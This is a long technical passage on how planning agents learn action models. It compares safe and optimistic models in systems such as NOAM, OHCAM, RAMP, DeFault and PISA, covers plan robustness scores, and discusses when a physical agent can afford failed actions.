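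To choose an action, OHCAM uses entropy to measure how evenly the hypotheses' weight is split among the outcomes they predict. Suppose the gripper is about to lift one of two blocks that may be magnetic. Hypotheses with 40% of the weight predict that one block will move, others with 50% predict that both will, and the remaining 10% predict failure. The entropy is 1.36 bits. For another action with a 90% to 10% split between two outcomes, it would be 0.47 bits, so OHCAM would prefer the lift.

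Useful states may again be several steps away. OHCAM picks a model at random according to the weights, simulates a sequence of actions under it and adds up the expected disagreement. After repeating this many times, it carries out the first action of the sequence with the highest total and starts again. OHCAM therefore relies on a plausible model instead of taking a cautious route as OLAM does, and its next action is not guaranteed to work.

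*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* compares OHCAM with other learners after 100 actions in each of six domains. Conditional-SAM, which extends SAM to conditional effects, learned from expert demonstrations with some random actions mixed in.

| Domain | Tasks solved by OHCAM | Tasks solved by OLAM | Tasks solved by Conditional-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
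| Satellite | 96% | 20% | 100% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Miconic | 100% | 0% | 82% |
| CityCar | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Nurikabe | 96% | 0% | 0% |

OLAM's scores of zero in five domains are weak evidence of how well it chooses experiments, because it cannot represent the conditional effects in those domains. The satellite domain has no conditional effects, but OLAM's results there varied widely. Its average of 20% and standard deviation of 40 points would be consistent with one perfect run and four runs that solved nothing. In Lamanna and colleagues' own test, which had no 100-action limit, OLAM learned a satellite domain exactly.

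A fairer way to test OHCAM's choices is to give the same learner different data. The other learners solved more tasks with the actions OHCAM chose than with random actions. Within 100 actions of its own choosing, OHCAM did about as well as it did with expert demonstrations.

The researchers also used a Kinova Gen3 robot arm, where errors in perception and movement made about 5% of the data wrong. The arm made 250 attempts in each of two settings, one with magnetic blocks and one with the sponge and plate. OHCAM's models solved all ten block tasks and all five cleaning tasks, while a simple model without conditional effects solved two of each. Conditional-SAM could not handle the errors, and its model produced no plans for the block tasks.

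### A shared test bed

AMLGym's *Active Algorithms* limits its comparisons to fully observable, deterministic environments. The package includes OLAM, the information-gain learner, and an agent that acts at random and then applies SAM to the results. By default, the random agent gets 100 steps and OLAM gets up to 10,000, so a fair comparison requires setting the limits by hand.

The information-gain learner can return either of two models, labeled "safe" and "complete" in AMLGym. The "safe" model follows the same rule as VSLAM's safe model. The "complete" model requires only the certain preconditions and applies all possible effects. It is optimistic but not complete in Aineto and Scala's sense, because it predicts a single outcome in which every possible effect happens at once, and the real outcome may differ.

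AMLGym scores a learned model by how closely it resembles the true one, how many problems it solves, and how well it predicts when actions work and what they do. None of these scores includes the number of failures during learning, so two agents can get the same scores even if one failed ten times and the other thousands of times.

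## Switching between the two models while solving tasks

OLAM and PLEX explore to learn, but most agents also have tasks to carry out. Each time a task arrives, the agent has to decide which model to plan with and what to do if that model yields no plan.

### Three policies for one tower

Take the gripper that has seen only A picked up and stacked on B, and ask it to build the three-block tower. Its safe model contains no plan and its complete model contains one, so the agent doesn't know whether the task is possible. Aineto and Scala describe the complete model as a way to speculate about whether a plan exists. The agent can act on that speculation in different ways:

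- A strict agent executes only safe plans. The gripper leaves the blocks alone while a second gripper on a test table, or a simulator, tries optimistic plans. Once a test run has placed a block on one that is not on the table, the safe model loses its false precondition, and the real gripper can build the tower without a failure.
- A safe-first agent looks for a safe plan, finds none and tries an optimistic plan with the real gripper.
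- An always-optimistic agent never looks for a safe plan. On this task, it does the same as the safe-first agent.

Safe-first and always-optimistic agents behave differently when a safe plan exists. Suppose the task is only to put A on B. The safe-first agent follows the safe model's plan, pick-up(A), stack(A, B), and completes the task. The always-optimistic agent uses the optimistic model, in which stack has no preconditions because there is no evidence yet that it needs any. The shortest plan in that model is stack(A, B) alone, which fails because the gripper is empty, though the agent learns from the failure.

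NOAM follows the safe-first policy, but Mordoch and colleagues also tested an always-optimistic version. Mehta and colleagues' mistake-bounded planner and a learner that Sreedharan and Katz published in 2023 are also always optimistic. *RAMP* (Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sreedharan and Katz's learner works. It starts by assuming that every action works in every state and makes every fact true. Fast planners then produce a varied set of plans for the goal, and the agent runs them. Most of the early plans fail, but their results correct the model and train a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that is guaranteed to reach the goal eventually.

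None of the experiments with SAM, OLAM, NOAM or RAMP tests the strict policy.

### NOAM's loop

NOAM receives one task at a time and calls each an episode. It proceeds as follows:

1. Look for a plan with the safe model. If there is one, execute it and end the episode.
2. Otherwise, look for a plan with the optimistic model, which SVRAM supplies. If there is one, execute it, and end the episode if it reaches the goal.
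3. If neither model yields a plan, or if an action in the optimistic plan fails, explore, preferring actions whose success or failure the data do not already settle.
4. Add the successes and failures to the data and update both models.

When a plan fails, NOAM explores from the state where the plan left it instead of making a new plan. The episode still counts as solved if NOAM happens to reach the goal while exploring.

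Each episode starts from the initial state of its own task, so damage done in one episode doesn't carry over to the next. Outside a simulator, an agent can rarely start over like this. Gil (1996), in *Planning experiments resolving interactions between two planning spaces*, points out that a plan that looks adequate for one task can make another harder or even impossible, because the two compete for resources or because an action cannot be undone. EXPO had to account for this when planning experiments alongside its main task. For example, an agent that uses a truck's last fuel on an experiment may learn exactly how much fuel a trip needs but miss its delivery.

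Mordoch and colleagues tested NOAM in simulation on nine domains with 100 problems each. They trained on 80 problems and tested on 20, repeating this five times with different splits. They kept only problems that at least one of their two planners could solve with the true model, so if a learned model yields no plan for a test problem, the cause is the model or the planner.

### Missing plans and slow planners

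After training, Mordoch and colleagues gave the test problems to each model separately. The table shows what happened, as a percentage of problems.

| Domain | Safe: solved | Safe: no plan exists | Safe: timed out | Optimistic: solved | Optimistic: timed out | Optimistic: plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 97 | 3 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 3 |
| Depots | 71 | 2 | 27 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Driverlog | 53 | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
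| Farmland | 95 | 1 | 0 | 91 | 0 | 5 |
| Minecraft pogo stick | 81 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 0 | 76 |
| Rovers | 50 | 46 | 4 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Sailing | 71 | 0 | 29 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
| Satellite | 24 | 15 | 61 | 71 | 27 | 2 |
| Minecraft wooden sword | 96 | 4 | 0 | 93 | 0 | 7 |

In Farmland, another 4% of the plans missed a numeric goal because of rounding.

With the safe model, the planner failed to solve 50% of the problems in Rovers and 47% in Driverlog. In Rovers, it usually established that the safe model contained no plan, so the model was too strict. In Driverlog, it always ran out of time before it could establish this, so some of those problems may have had safe plans that it was too slow to find.

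Averaged over the nine domains, about 10% of the problems had no plan under the safe model, and the planner timed out on 19%. Slow planning may therefore have limited the safe model more than missing coverage did. The many inequalities of a convex hull slow the planner down. A typical Driverlog problem also has about 12,000 concrete actions to choose from, and the largest has 89,000.

In Driverlog, as NOAM gathered more data, the share of training problems it solved with its safe model rose at first and later fell, although a safe model allows more transitions as successes accumulate. Mordoch and colleagues suggest that the model became too complex for the planner.

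When a safe-first agent times out, it switches to the optimistic model and may take a risk even though a safe plan exists, so a timeout matters more for it than for an agent that would simply give up. The agent could avoid some of these risks by checking the optimistic model's plan against the safe model. If the safe model allows every step and predicts that the plan reaches the goal, the plan is certain to work. Finding a plan can take a very long search, but checking one only requires testing each action's preconditions in turn. With 3,300 inequalities, the average size of N-SAM's satellite model after 50 traces, checking the numeric conditions of a 30-step plan takes at most 99,000 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly. NOAM's published loop does not include this check. In Driverlog, where the optimistic model solved everything, the check would show how many of its plans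 the safe model could guarantee.

No planner using the optimistic model reported a test problem as unsolvable, although this could have happened because SVRAM's model is not complete.

### Comparing the policies on the same results

These results also give a rough comparison of the three policies for an agent that stops learning after its 80 training episodes. A strict agent solves whatever the safe model solves. A safe-first agent also solves any further tasks that the optimistic model can add, so in each domain it does at least as well as the better of the two models. It can run into a failing plan only on tasks that the safe model left unsolved. Averaged over the nine domains, this gives:

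| Policy | Problems solved | Problems on which a plan failed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 71% | 0% |
| Safe-first | at least 88% | at most 6% |
| Always-optimistic | 80% | 12% |

After learning ends, a safe-first agent is therefore better than an always-optimistic one in both respects. Much of the difference comes from the pogo stick domain, where the always-optimistic agent's plan fails on 76% of problems, while a safe-first agent's can fail on at most 19%.

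The failures in that domain are surprising, because SVRAM's preconditions looked almost perfect there. Their precision rounded to 1.00, and the numeric effects had no measurable error. If each step independently had a 99.5% chance of working, a plan would need about 285 steps before its chance of success fell to 24%.

A more likely explanation is that the planner tends to choose plans that rely on the model's mistakes. To make a pogo stick, the agent has to collect enough of several materials and follow a series of recipes. If the model underestimates how much of one material a recipe needs, the shortest plan skips some of the collecting and fails when the agent reaches that recipe. Mordoch and colleagues measured precision on valid plans and random actions, which may rarely reach the few states where the model is wrong.

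### When trying the safe plan first slows learning

The comparison is different while the agent is still learning, because it can use information from its failures in later tasks. Mordoch and colleagues compared five versions of the agent by the percentage of training problems each solved over all 80 episodes. In the table, random exploration means that the agent chooses any action at random, and informed exploration means that it favors informative actions, as NOAM does.

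| Domain | Safe model only, random exploration | Always-optimistic, random | Safe-first, random | Always-optimistic, informed | Safe-first, informed (NOAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 16 | 91 | 93 | 91 | 94 |
| Depots | 59 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 94 |
| Driverlog | 50 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Farmland | 92 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| Minecraft pogo stick | 3 | 6 | 24 | 58 | 75 |
| Rovers | 43 | 63 | 67 | 66 | 56 |
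| Sailing | 0 | 15 | 30 | 34 | 67 |
| Satellite | 3 | 43 | 28 | 44 | 40 |
| Minecraft wooden sword | 78 | 91 | 89 | 98 | 99 |

The version with only a safe model did worst in every domain, and in sailing it solved none of the training problems. Like a strict agent, it plans only with the safe model, but it explores in the same environment where it does its tasks, so it still has failures. It also explores at random.

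Trying the safe plan first helped most where optimistic plans tend to fail. With informed exploration, it raised the success rate by 17 points in the pogo stick domain and by 33 in sailing. In both domains, using informed instead of random exploration raised the success rate by about as much or more, so how the agent explores can matter as much as which model it plans with.

NOAM fell behind the always-optimistic agent in two domains, Rovers and Satellite, because, according to Mordoch and colleagues, it learned nothing from its safe plans. They suggest that an agent might do well to use an optimistic plan even when it has a safe one, risking failure to gain information.

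Their explanation fits Satellite better than Rovers. If the lost information were the full explanation, trying the safe plan first should also lower the success rate when the agents explore at random. It does in Satellite, from 43% to 28%, but in Rovers it raises the rate from 63% to 67%, the best result of any version there. NOAM drops to 56% only when it combines safe plans with informed exploration. Mordoch and colleagues observe that random exploration covered the Rovers environment better, but they don't say why informed exploration helped the always-optimistic agent slightly and hurt the safe-first one. Some of these differences may also be noise, since the paper gives no margins of error for them.

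The larger gap in the evidence is that Mordoch and colleagues do not report how many actions failed. They report the share of training episodes in which an optimistic plan failed, but the exploration that follows ends only after 100 successful steps or 50,000 failed attempts, so such an episode might contain one failure or tens of thousands. Over 80 episodes, these limits would permit about four million failed attempts. The success rates therefore show which policy solves the most tasks when failures don't matter, but not which one a physical agent should use, because an always-optimistic agent might have gained its four points in Satellite through a handful of extra failures or many thousands.

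### Falling back on a learned habit

When the safe model yields no plan, the agent can fall back on reinforcement learning instead of an optimistic model. RAMP, which Benyamin and colleagues released in April 2026, does this with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains a neural network to choose actions likely to lead to a reward.

At the start of each episode, a planner looks for a plan using a safe model learned by N-SAM*. If it finds one, the agent executes it. Otherwise, PPO chooses actions one at a time until the agent reaches the goal or has taken 1,500 steps. Both learners then train on the record of the episode, so N-SAM* can use new successes from PPO's exploration to update the safe model, and PPO can imitate the planner's good examples.

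PPO does not easily learn from another program's plans because it limits how much its policy can change in one update, to keep training stable. If the policy gave the planner's action a low probability, this limit can prevent PPO from learning from it. RAMP avoids this by treating the planned action as the only one available at that step. It also stops PPO from repeating an action in a state where that action has already failed. NOAM's tests for informative actions can also rule out attempts in states the agent has never visited.

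Benyamin and colleagues tested RAMP on small and large problems in four domains, limiting the planner to 60 seconds. The table shows how often the planner supplied a working plan during training, and the recall of the safe model's preconditions at the end.

| Domain | Episodes | Solved by the planner | Planner timed out | Recall of the safe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters, small | 100 | 97% | 1% | 0.96 |
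| Counters, large | 100 | 97% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Sailing, small | 100 | 87% | 1% | 0.70 |
| Sailing, large | 100 | 85% | 7% | 0.85 |
| Depot, small | 1,000 | 99.6% | 0.3% | 0.13 |
| Depot, large | 1,000 | 93% | 6% | 0.22 |
| Pogo stick, small | 300 | 57% | 37% | 0.68 |
| Pogo stick, large | 300 | 0.1% | 94% | 0.73 |

In the small depot problems, a model that allowed only 13% of the valid actions was enough for nearly every episode. In the large pogo stick problems, the model was almost useless even though it allowed 73% of the valid actions, because the planner could not search it within 60 seconds. RAMP did no better than PPO alone on these problems.

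The depot result is partly due to the design of the test. Each domain had only 50 problems of each size, all with the same goal, so in 1,000 episodes each depot problem came up about 20 times. The safe model had to cover only the transitions that these tasks use. An agent with more varied goals would probably need its fallback more often.

In the large depot problems, PPO on its own never reached the goal, but with RAMP the planner solved 93% of the episodes. PPO has no reward to learn from until it first succeeds, because the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The safe model, however, learns from every action that works, even in episodes that fail. Once those episodes include each necessary action in enough situations, the planner can combine the actions into a plan that PPO never found.

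*Integrating Reinforcement Learning, Action Model Learning, and Numeric Planning* (Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version on the two Minecraft crafting tasks. When the planner found no complete plan, the agent followed its learned policy, and this version also used the model to look for shortcuts in the route. Some of the resulting plans were about a hundred times shorter than those of the reinforcement learning algorithms tested.

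Neither paper compares RAMP with NOAM, so it is unclear whether PPO or an optimistic model makes the better fallback. RAMP's results also do not include a count of failed actions. The NOAM paper does compare NOAM with PPO under the same training limits. On new problems, PPO solved 61% in the wooden sword domain and 1% in the pogo stick domain, while NOAM's safe model solved 96% and 81%. PPO seems to need far more training than an action model does. It also cannot tell which of its actions would resolve an uncertainty about the action model.

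### Practising somewhere else

Xuemei Wang's OBSERVER, from the mid-1990s, already kept a most specific and a most general version of each action's preconditions. It learned an initial set of cautious preconditions by observing experts solve problems, then practised on problems of its own. During practice, it planned with the general preconditions so that an unnecessary requirement would not keep it from trying an action. When an action failed, OBSERVER repaired its plan and continued the task, whereas NOAM would abandon the plan and explore. In tests on process planning (working out the steps for manufacturing a part), practice contributed significantly to what OBSERVER learned.

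OBSERVER is thus an always-optimistic learner, but it practised in a simulator. The strict policy requires this, and also a real agent that keeps working with the cautious preconditions in the meantime. Such caution matters in mission-critical domains, the intended setting of *Learning Safe Numeric Action Models* (Mordoch, Juba and Stern, 2023), where learning by trial and error is not an option.

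With a perfect copy of the environment, a strict agent could eventually solve every task that a safe-first agent solves. If an optimistic plan reaches the goal in the copy, the agent has observed each of its transitions succeed. SAM and N-SAM* allow every observed transition, so the plan is now safe. The agent can repeat it from the same starting state in the real environment without searching again, so this works even if the planner is slow. However, the agent has to finish the test before it can start the real task.

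An imperfect copy is a more serious problem, especially if it is too lenient. An action can then succeed in the copy that would fail in reality. As with the camera error, the agent would drop a real precondition, and a supposedly safe plan could fail. If the copy is too strict, some actions fail there that would work in reality. These false failures make the agent's optimistic model too narrow, so the agent may wrongly conclude that a task is impossible, but they don't affect its safe model. A test setting for a strict agent should therefore err on the side of refusing actions.

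Such a setting is often hard to obtain. *Knowledge Acquisition, Validation, and Maintenance in a Planning System*, which concerns automated image processing, notes that learners like OBSERVER rely on a simulator and that in many cases there isn't one. Writing one for this purpose is also somewhat circular, because a programmer who specifies when each action succeeds has already written down the preconditions that the agent was meant to learn. A simulator is more useful if it computes success from something more basic, such as the shapes and weights of the blocks, so that the preconditions follow from the physics. A second gripper and a spare set of blocks would avoid the problem, but someone would have to pay for any damage the gripper caused.

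## Between the extremes: counting the models in which a plan fails

When a safe-first agent has no safe plan, it takes whatever plan it finds with its optimistic model. Some of these plans are much more likely to succeed than others. One may fail only if three separate suspicions are all true, while another fails if any one of them is. The agent can compare these plans by calculating the share of consistent models in which each plan reaches the goal.

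If some models are more likely than others, the agent adds up their probabilities instead. With M_D again standing for the set of models that agree with the data, the score of a plan π is

R(π) = the sum of Pr(M) over all M in M_D in which π reaches the goal.

In *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2013) call this the plan's robustness. An agent can set a minimum robustness and choose the plan that meets it and uses the fewest resources.

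### Three ways over a mountain pass

Suppose a truck has crossed a mountain pass once, with its headlights on and snow chains on its wheels. Crossing may require the headlights, the chains, both or neither. The truck is now back at the start with no chains and a blown headlight fuse. Replacing the fuse takes 10 minutes and fitting the chains takes 30. The agent considers three plans:

| What crossing requires | Cross at once | Fix headlights, cross | Fix headlights, fit chains, cross |
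|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Works | Works | Works |
| Headlights only | Fails | Works | Works |
| Chains only | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Both | Fails | Fails | Works |
| **Score if all four are equally likely** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Preparation time** | 0 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |

If the agent requires a score of 0.2, it crosses at once. If it requires 0.4, it fixes the headlights first, and if it requires anything above 0.5, it also fits the chains.

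The choice also depends on the probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks that crossing requires headlights with probability 0.9 and, independently, chains with probability 0.2. Crossing at once then scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and fixing only the headlights scores 0.8. An agent that needs a score of at least 0.7 can now leave the chains off.

Robertson (2012), in *Planning in Incomplete Domains*, points out that an action with unknown effects differs from a random one because it does the same thing every time. Unknown preconditions also stay the same from one trip to the next. If crossing requires chains, the truck will fail without them on every trip. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that the plan will work on about eight trips out of ten.

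### What scores of one and zero mean

A plan scores 1 exactly when the safe model allows it, provided that preconditions are lists of literals and each action has succeeded at least once. Any plan the safe model allows works in every consistent model, because all of these models include the safe model's transitions. The safe model also fits the data, so it is one of the models the agent counts, and any plan it doesn't allow fails in at least one of them.

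The other end of the scale is less tidy. Every plan with a score above zero is in the complete model, but the complete model can also contain plans that score zero. Take the earlier action with two facts, p and q, which succeeded when p was true and q false. It then failed when p was false and q true, so it may require p, not-q or both. Now consider a plan that has to use the action twice, once where p and q both hold and once where neither does:

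| Possible precondition | First use: p and q hold | Second use: neither holds |
|---|---|---|
| p | Works | Fails |
| not q | Fails | Works |
| p and not q | Fails | Fails |

The plan fails whichever precondition is the real one. The complete model still allows it, because each use of the action can meet a different one of the model's alternative precondition lists. An agent that executes the plan will still find out which use fails first.

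The failed trial makes this possible. If the agent has seen only successes, it can describe its uncertainty as a list of possible preconditions and effects, each of which may be real or not regardless of the others. For this case, Nguyen (2014) proves in *Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models* that any plan that works under the most optimistic reading works in at least one model. This is because the optimistic reading, which drops every possible precondition and deletion and keeps every possible addition, is itself one of the models. After an ambiguous failure, no single most permissive model exists.

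Some planners judge a plan by how well it does in the worst possible model, instead of by the share of models in which it works. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) does this for actions with random outcomes, and its method greatly reduced catastrophic failures in two test domains where the planner's model was wrong. When the agent only cares whether a deterministic plan reaches its goal, this criterion only separates safe plans, which work in every possible model, from plans that fail in at least one, however unlikely that model is.

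### Counting risks instead of models

An early method avoided probabilities altogether. Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, start from a model that is correct as far as it goes but may omit preconditions and effects. They list four kinds of risk in a plan:

- An action may have an unlisted precondition that is false when the agent uses it.
- An action may have an unlisted effect that undoes something a later step needs.
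- According to the model, one of an action's listed preconditions will be false.
- The plan relies on an effect that the model does not list.

The last two arise only when the model predicts that the plan will fail. For any other plan, the program finds all the risks in one pass from the last action to the first. A human expert can remove some of these risks by stating, for example, that an action's list of preconditions is complete. Garland and Lesh prove that a plan with no risks cannot fail.

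Counting risks can affect the order of actions. Suppose one action needs a fact that is true at the start, and a second action, which might make that fact false, could go before or after it. The plan has fewer risks if the action that needs the fact goes first, because the other action then can't make the fact false beforehand. Adding a step that restores a fact just before the agent needs it can also lower the count.

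Garland and Lesh tested the idea on two sets of artificial problems, using a model with some preconditions and effects hidden. In the first set, the program ordered seven actions, and in the second, it chose between two actions at each of ten steps.

| Plans considered | Success rate when choosing the order | Success rate when choosing the actions |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| The half with the fewest risks | 83.1% | 79.8% |
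| The tenth with the fewest risks | 87.6% | 85.4% |

These gains required no information about where the gaps were, but Garland and Lesh had designed the problems so that 65% to 85% of plans would work. When they first tried hiding small parts of standard planning domains, almost every plan failed, which left little to gain from choosing the plan with the fewest risks.

The count can also mislead. Even if one plan has only some of another's risks, it can fail where the other succeeds, because the other may include an action with an unlisted effect that happens to repair the damage.

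### How DeFault traces the causes of failure

Garland and Lesh's program evaluates plans that another planner has already produced. Weber and Bryce (2011), in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, built a planner called DeFault that considers possible failures while it searches. It also recognises failures that happen only when two or more unknown features combine. Its input lists the known and possible preconditions and effects of each action, as in this example:

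| Action | Known | Possible |
|---|---|---|
| a | Requires p and q | Requires r; makes r true; makes p false |
| b | Requires p; makes r true and p false | Makes q false |
| c | Requires r; makes g true | Requires q |

At the start, p and q are true, and the goal is g. DeFault simulates the plan a, b, c under the most optimistic reading and attaches a label to each fact and action, recording which possible features would make that fact false or that action fail:

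1. Since r is false at the start, a fails if it requires r.
2. Since b requires p, b fails if a makes p false.
3. Since b makes r true, c has its known precondition. But c fails if it requires q and b has made q false.
4. A failed action spoils the rest of the plan, so each action's label also includes the labels of the actions before it.

The plan therefore has three possible causes of failure, two involving a single feature and one requiring two features together. The five possible features give 32 models, and the plan works in six of them, a score of 3/16. Leaving out *a* removes both single-feature causes, so the shorter plan *b*, *c* works in 24 of the 32 models, a score of 3/4.

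Counting the models exactly can be slow, so DeFault can count causes of failure instead. It compares plans first by their number of single-feature causes, then by their number of two-feature causes, and so on. This is reasonable because, if every feature is equally likely to be real or not, a single-feature cause makes the plan fail in half of the models and a two-feature cause makes it fail in a quarter. But the ranking is sometimes wrong. A plan with three two-feature causes that share no features succeeds in (3/4)³, or about 42%, of the models, yet it ranks above a plan with one single-feature cause, which succeeds in 50%.

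Weber and Bryce compared several versions of DeFault in four domains, including a modular printer and a model of chemical reactions in cells. Some problems had up to ten thousand possible features. On 629 problems, the version that counted only single-feature causes found a better plan than a version that ignored uncertainty, and on 155 it found a worse one. But it solved only 1,075 problems within the 20-minute limit, while the version that ignored uncertainty solved 1,751. Exact counting solved 1,005, so the approximation saved time without an obvious loss of quality.

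DeFault mainly looks for short plans and uses the causes of failure to choose between similar options. It does not search for the highest possible score. Weber and Bryce found that giving priority to the causes of failure made the planner much slower.

### Goalie learns while it acts

Weber and Bryce also built an agent, Goalie, that executes DeFault's plans and learns from the results. Unlike most of the agents described so far, it receives no signal when an action fails. If the state changes, the action must have worked, and Goalie learns about its preconditions and effects much as VSLAM does. If the state stays the same, the action may have failed, or it may have worked without changing anything. Goalie records both explanations in a logical formula, and later observations may show which is correct.

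The agent works as follows:

1. Get a plan from DeFault.
2. Before each action, check whether the formula implies that it must fail. If so, make a new plan.
3. Otherwise, execute the action and update the formula.
4. If the formula now implies that an earlier action must have failed, make a new plan.

Goalie attempts any action that might work, even if a later step is already known to fail, because it has no other way to learn. It ranks plans with fewer causes of failure higher but has no minimum score.

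The formula can record that at least one of two features is real without identifying which. When Goalie replans, however, it gives the planner only the features it has settled individually. DeFault may therefore count models that the formula already excludes, and Goalie has to catch the resulting mistakes at the second step.

In the simulations, planning with single-feature causes reduced the number of actions Goalie needed on problems that took around 100 steps. Goalie also replanned less often, which Weber and Bryce take as a sign of fewer failures. They present these results only as scatter plots, without averages, and do not count failed actions separately. Total computing time was similar on problems that took less than ten seconds. On harder ones, ignoring the uncertainty was often faster, by up to ten times. The extra computing time may cancel out the benefit for a simulated agent,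 but for a physical agent, avoiding a failure might be worth another minute of computing.

### Plans that include a backup

When planning, DeFault assumes that one failed action ruins the whole plan. Nguyen and colleagues instead assume that a failed action changes nothing and the agent continues to the next step, so a plan can include backup actions.

In their example, the first action is certain to achieve the goal if it works, but it may have a precondition that is false. The second action always works and may also achieve the goal. If each possibility has probability 1/2, the two-step plan scores 3/4, because it fails only when the first action has the false precondition and the second doesn't achieve the goal. If the probability that the first action has the precondition rises to 0.9, the score falls to 0.55. Under DeFault's assumption, the plan would score 0.5 in the first case and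 0.1 in the second.

The two assumptions can give the same plan opposite scores. Suppose the truck tries to cross the pass at once, then fixes its headlights, fits its chains and tries again. If the first attempt works, the second does nothing, because the truck is already on the other side. If the first fails, the second is certain to work. The plan scores 1 under Nguyen and colleagues' assumption, even though the safe model forbids its first step. It scores 0 under DeFault's assumption, because one of the two attempts always fails. The rule that only safe plans score 1 therefore holds only when every step has to work.

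To find plans that reach a required score, Nguyen and colleagues translate the problem into one that an existing planner can solve. They turn each possible feature into a hidden fact that is fixed from the start, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that succeeds with high enough probability without observing those facts.

They tested this on a delivery problem in which robots load heavy containers onto trucks. Robots from the same manufacturer share a design, which has a 0.7 probability of being unable to lift the containers. Using robots from k manufacturers gives a score of 1 − 0.7^k, so one manufacturer gives 0.3 and two give 0.51. Adding more robots from the same manufacturer does not help, because they would all have the same fault.

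With five manufacturers available, the planner took about four minutes to find a 48-action plan for a required score of 0.3. For 0.4, it took nine minutes and returned a 66-action plan that used robots from all five manufacturers. This shows that requiring a slightly higher score can lead to a much longer plan than necessary if the planner estimates scores poorly. No plan could reach 0.9, because using all five manufacturers gives a score of only 0.83.

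### The cost of counting

In *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models*, Nguyen and Kambhampati (2014) prove that computing a plan's exact score is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. A planner has to compare a huge number of partial plans, so computing an exact count for each would take too long. Their planner, PISA, instead uses lower and upper bounds that are quick to compute.

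Suppose a plan works if A or B is true and also A or C is true, where A, B and C are independent and each has probability 1/2. Each of the two conditions then holds with probability 3/4. Multiplying these probabilities gives a lower bound of 0.56, because conditions of this kind can only make each other more likely. The probability of the less likely condition is an upper bound, here 0.75. The exact score is 0.625. PISA uses the lower bound to guide its search and calculates the exact score only if the upper bound shows the plan might be good enough.

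Nguyen compared PISA with DeFault in five domains. In each domain, PISA found a strictly better plan for between 46% and 61% of the problems. In the card game Freecell, its scores were on average about 8,000 times higher. No score can exceed 1, so at least one of DeFault's plans must have scored below 1 in 8,000. A plan can improve this much and still be very unlikely to work, so the ratio does not show how many of PISA's plans an agent could sensibly execute.

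### Where the probabilities come from

Observations rule out models, but they don't determine how likely the remaining ones are. Nguyen and colleagues let the person who writes the model estimate these probabilities. In one example, the writer suspects a fault that would stop a gripper from lifting heavy balls, so they add "the ball is light" as a possible precondition and give it a weight. If the writer gives no estimate, the weight is 1/2.

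An agent that learns from its own data has no such expert, and weighting all models equally can mislead it. After stacking A on B once, the gripper still has 2,048 possible precondition lists for stack. The plan for the three-block tower works in half of them, those that do not require the lower block to be on the table, so it scores 1/2. After the failed attempt on a block that was neither clear nor on the table, 1,536 lists remain, and the plan works in 512 of them. Its score falls to 1/3, although the plan is correct and the failure had nothing to do with the table.

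A person would suspect that the action failed because the lower block was covered. If the agent had started with a probability of 0.9 that the lower block must be clear and 0.1 that it must be on the table, the score would have been 0.9 before the failure and 0.89 after. The agent could base such estimates on actions whose preconditions it already knows. If most of them require only a quarter of their candidate preconditions, a weight of 1/4 for each candidate is more sensible than 1/2. For a plan that violates two candidates, this raises the score from 0.25 to 0.56.

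Treating the possible features as independent can cause larger errors. To build a five-block tower from blocks on the table, the gripper has to stack three times on a block that is not on the table. All three steps depend on the same unknown precondition of stack, so the plan scores 1/2. But DeFault treats each concrete action separately, so it would count three independent chances of failure and give the plan 1/8. In Nguyen's comparison, treating actions separately produced up to 73,034 possible features for a single Freecell problem, which may help explain why some scores were so low.

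### Likely plans teach the agent less

An agent that always picks the plan with the highest score will learn slowly. On the mountain pass, the truck learns nothing from the safe plan, which uses both headlights and chains. If all four models are equally likely, crossing with only the headlights fixed provides one bit of information, and crossing with neither precaution provides 0.81 bits. If the truck has to make the trip a hundred times and only uses plans that score 1, it will fit chains every time, even though they may be unnecessary.

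A backup can provide both certainty and information. The truck can fix its headlights, try to cross, and fit the chains only if the attempt fails. It is then certain to get across, and the first attempt shows whether it needs chains when its headlights are on. This assumes that a failed attempt leaves the truck where it started. If the truck could slide off the road, the plan could fail, and its score would not measure how bad the failure might be.

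## When a physical agent may act on an optimistic model

Most of the studies described so far assume that failures are harmless. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on a real road a failure may wreck a truck.

### What makes a failure cheap

Four assumptions keep the price of optimism low:

1. A failed action changes nothing.
2. The agent always notices a failure.
3. The agent can get back to where it was.
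4. The trials run in a simulator.

Mordoch and colleagues rely on all four assumptions, and NOAM's limit of 50,000 failed attempts per episode would make no sense without them. Mehta and colleagues allow their mistake-bounded planner to run in the real world but recommend it only where mistakes are permissible. Their PLEX method also needs the third assumption.

How well the assumptions hold depends on the action. Compare a gripper that closes on air with a robot that drives off the side of a ramp:

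| Assumption | The gripper closes on air | The robot drives off the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Usually true, unless the fingers knock over a nearby block | False, since the robot is now on the floor and may be broken |
| The agent notices | True if a sensor measures the gap between the fingers | Uncertain, since the fall may disable the sensors |
| The agent can get back | True, since the gripper can open and try again | False, unless someone lifts the robot and repairs it |
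| The trials run in a simulator | Hardly necessary | Very useful, if the simulator models the edge correctly |

OHCAM's robot trials were closer to the first case, since the arm handled things like blocks and a sponge. But a gripper that lets go of a glass above a stone floor is in the same position as the robot on the ramp. The agent therefore has to judge how bad a failure would be for each action in each state.

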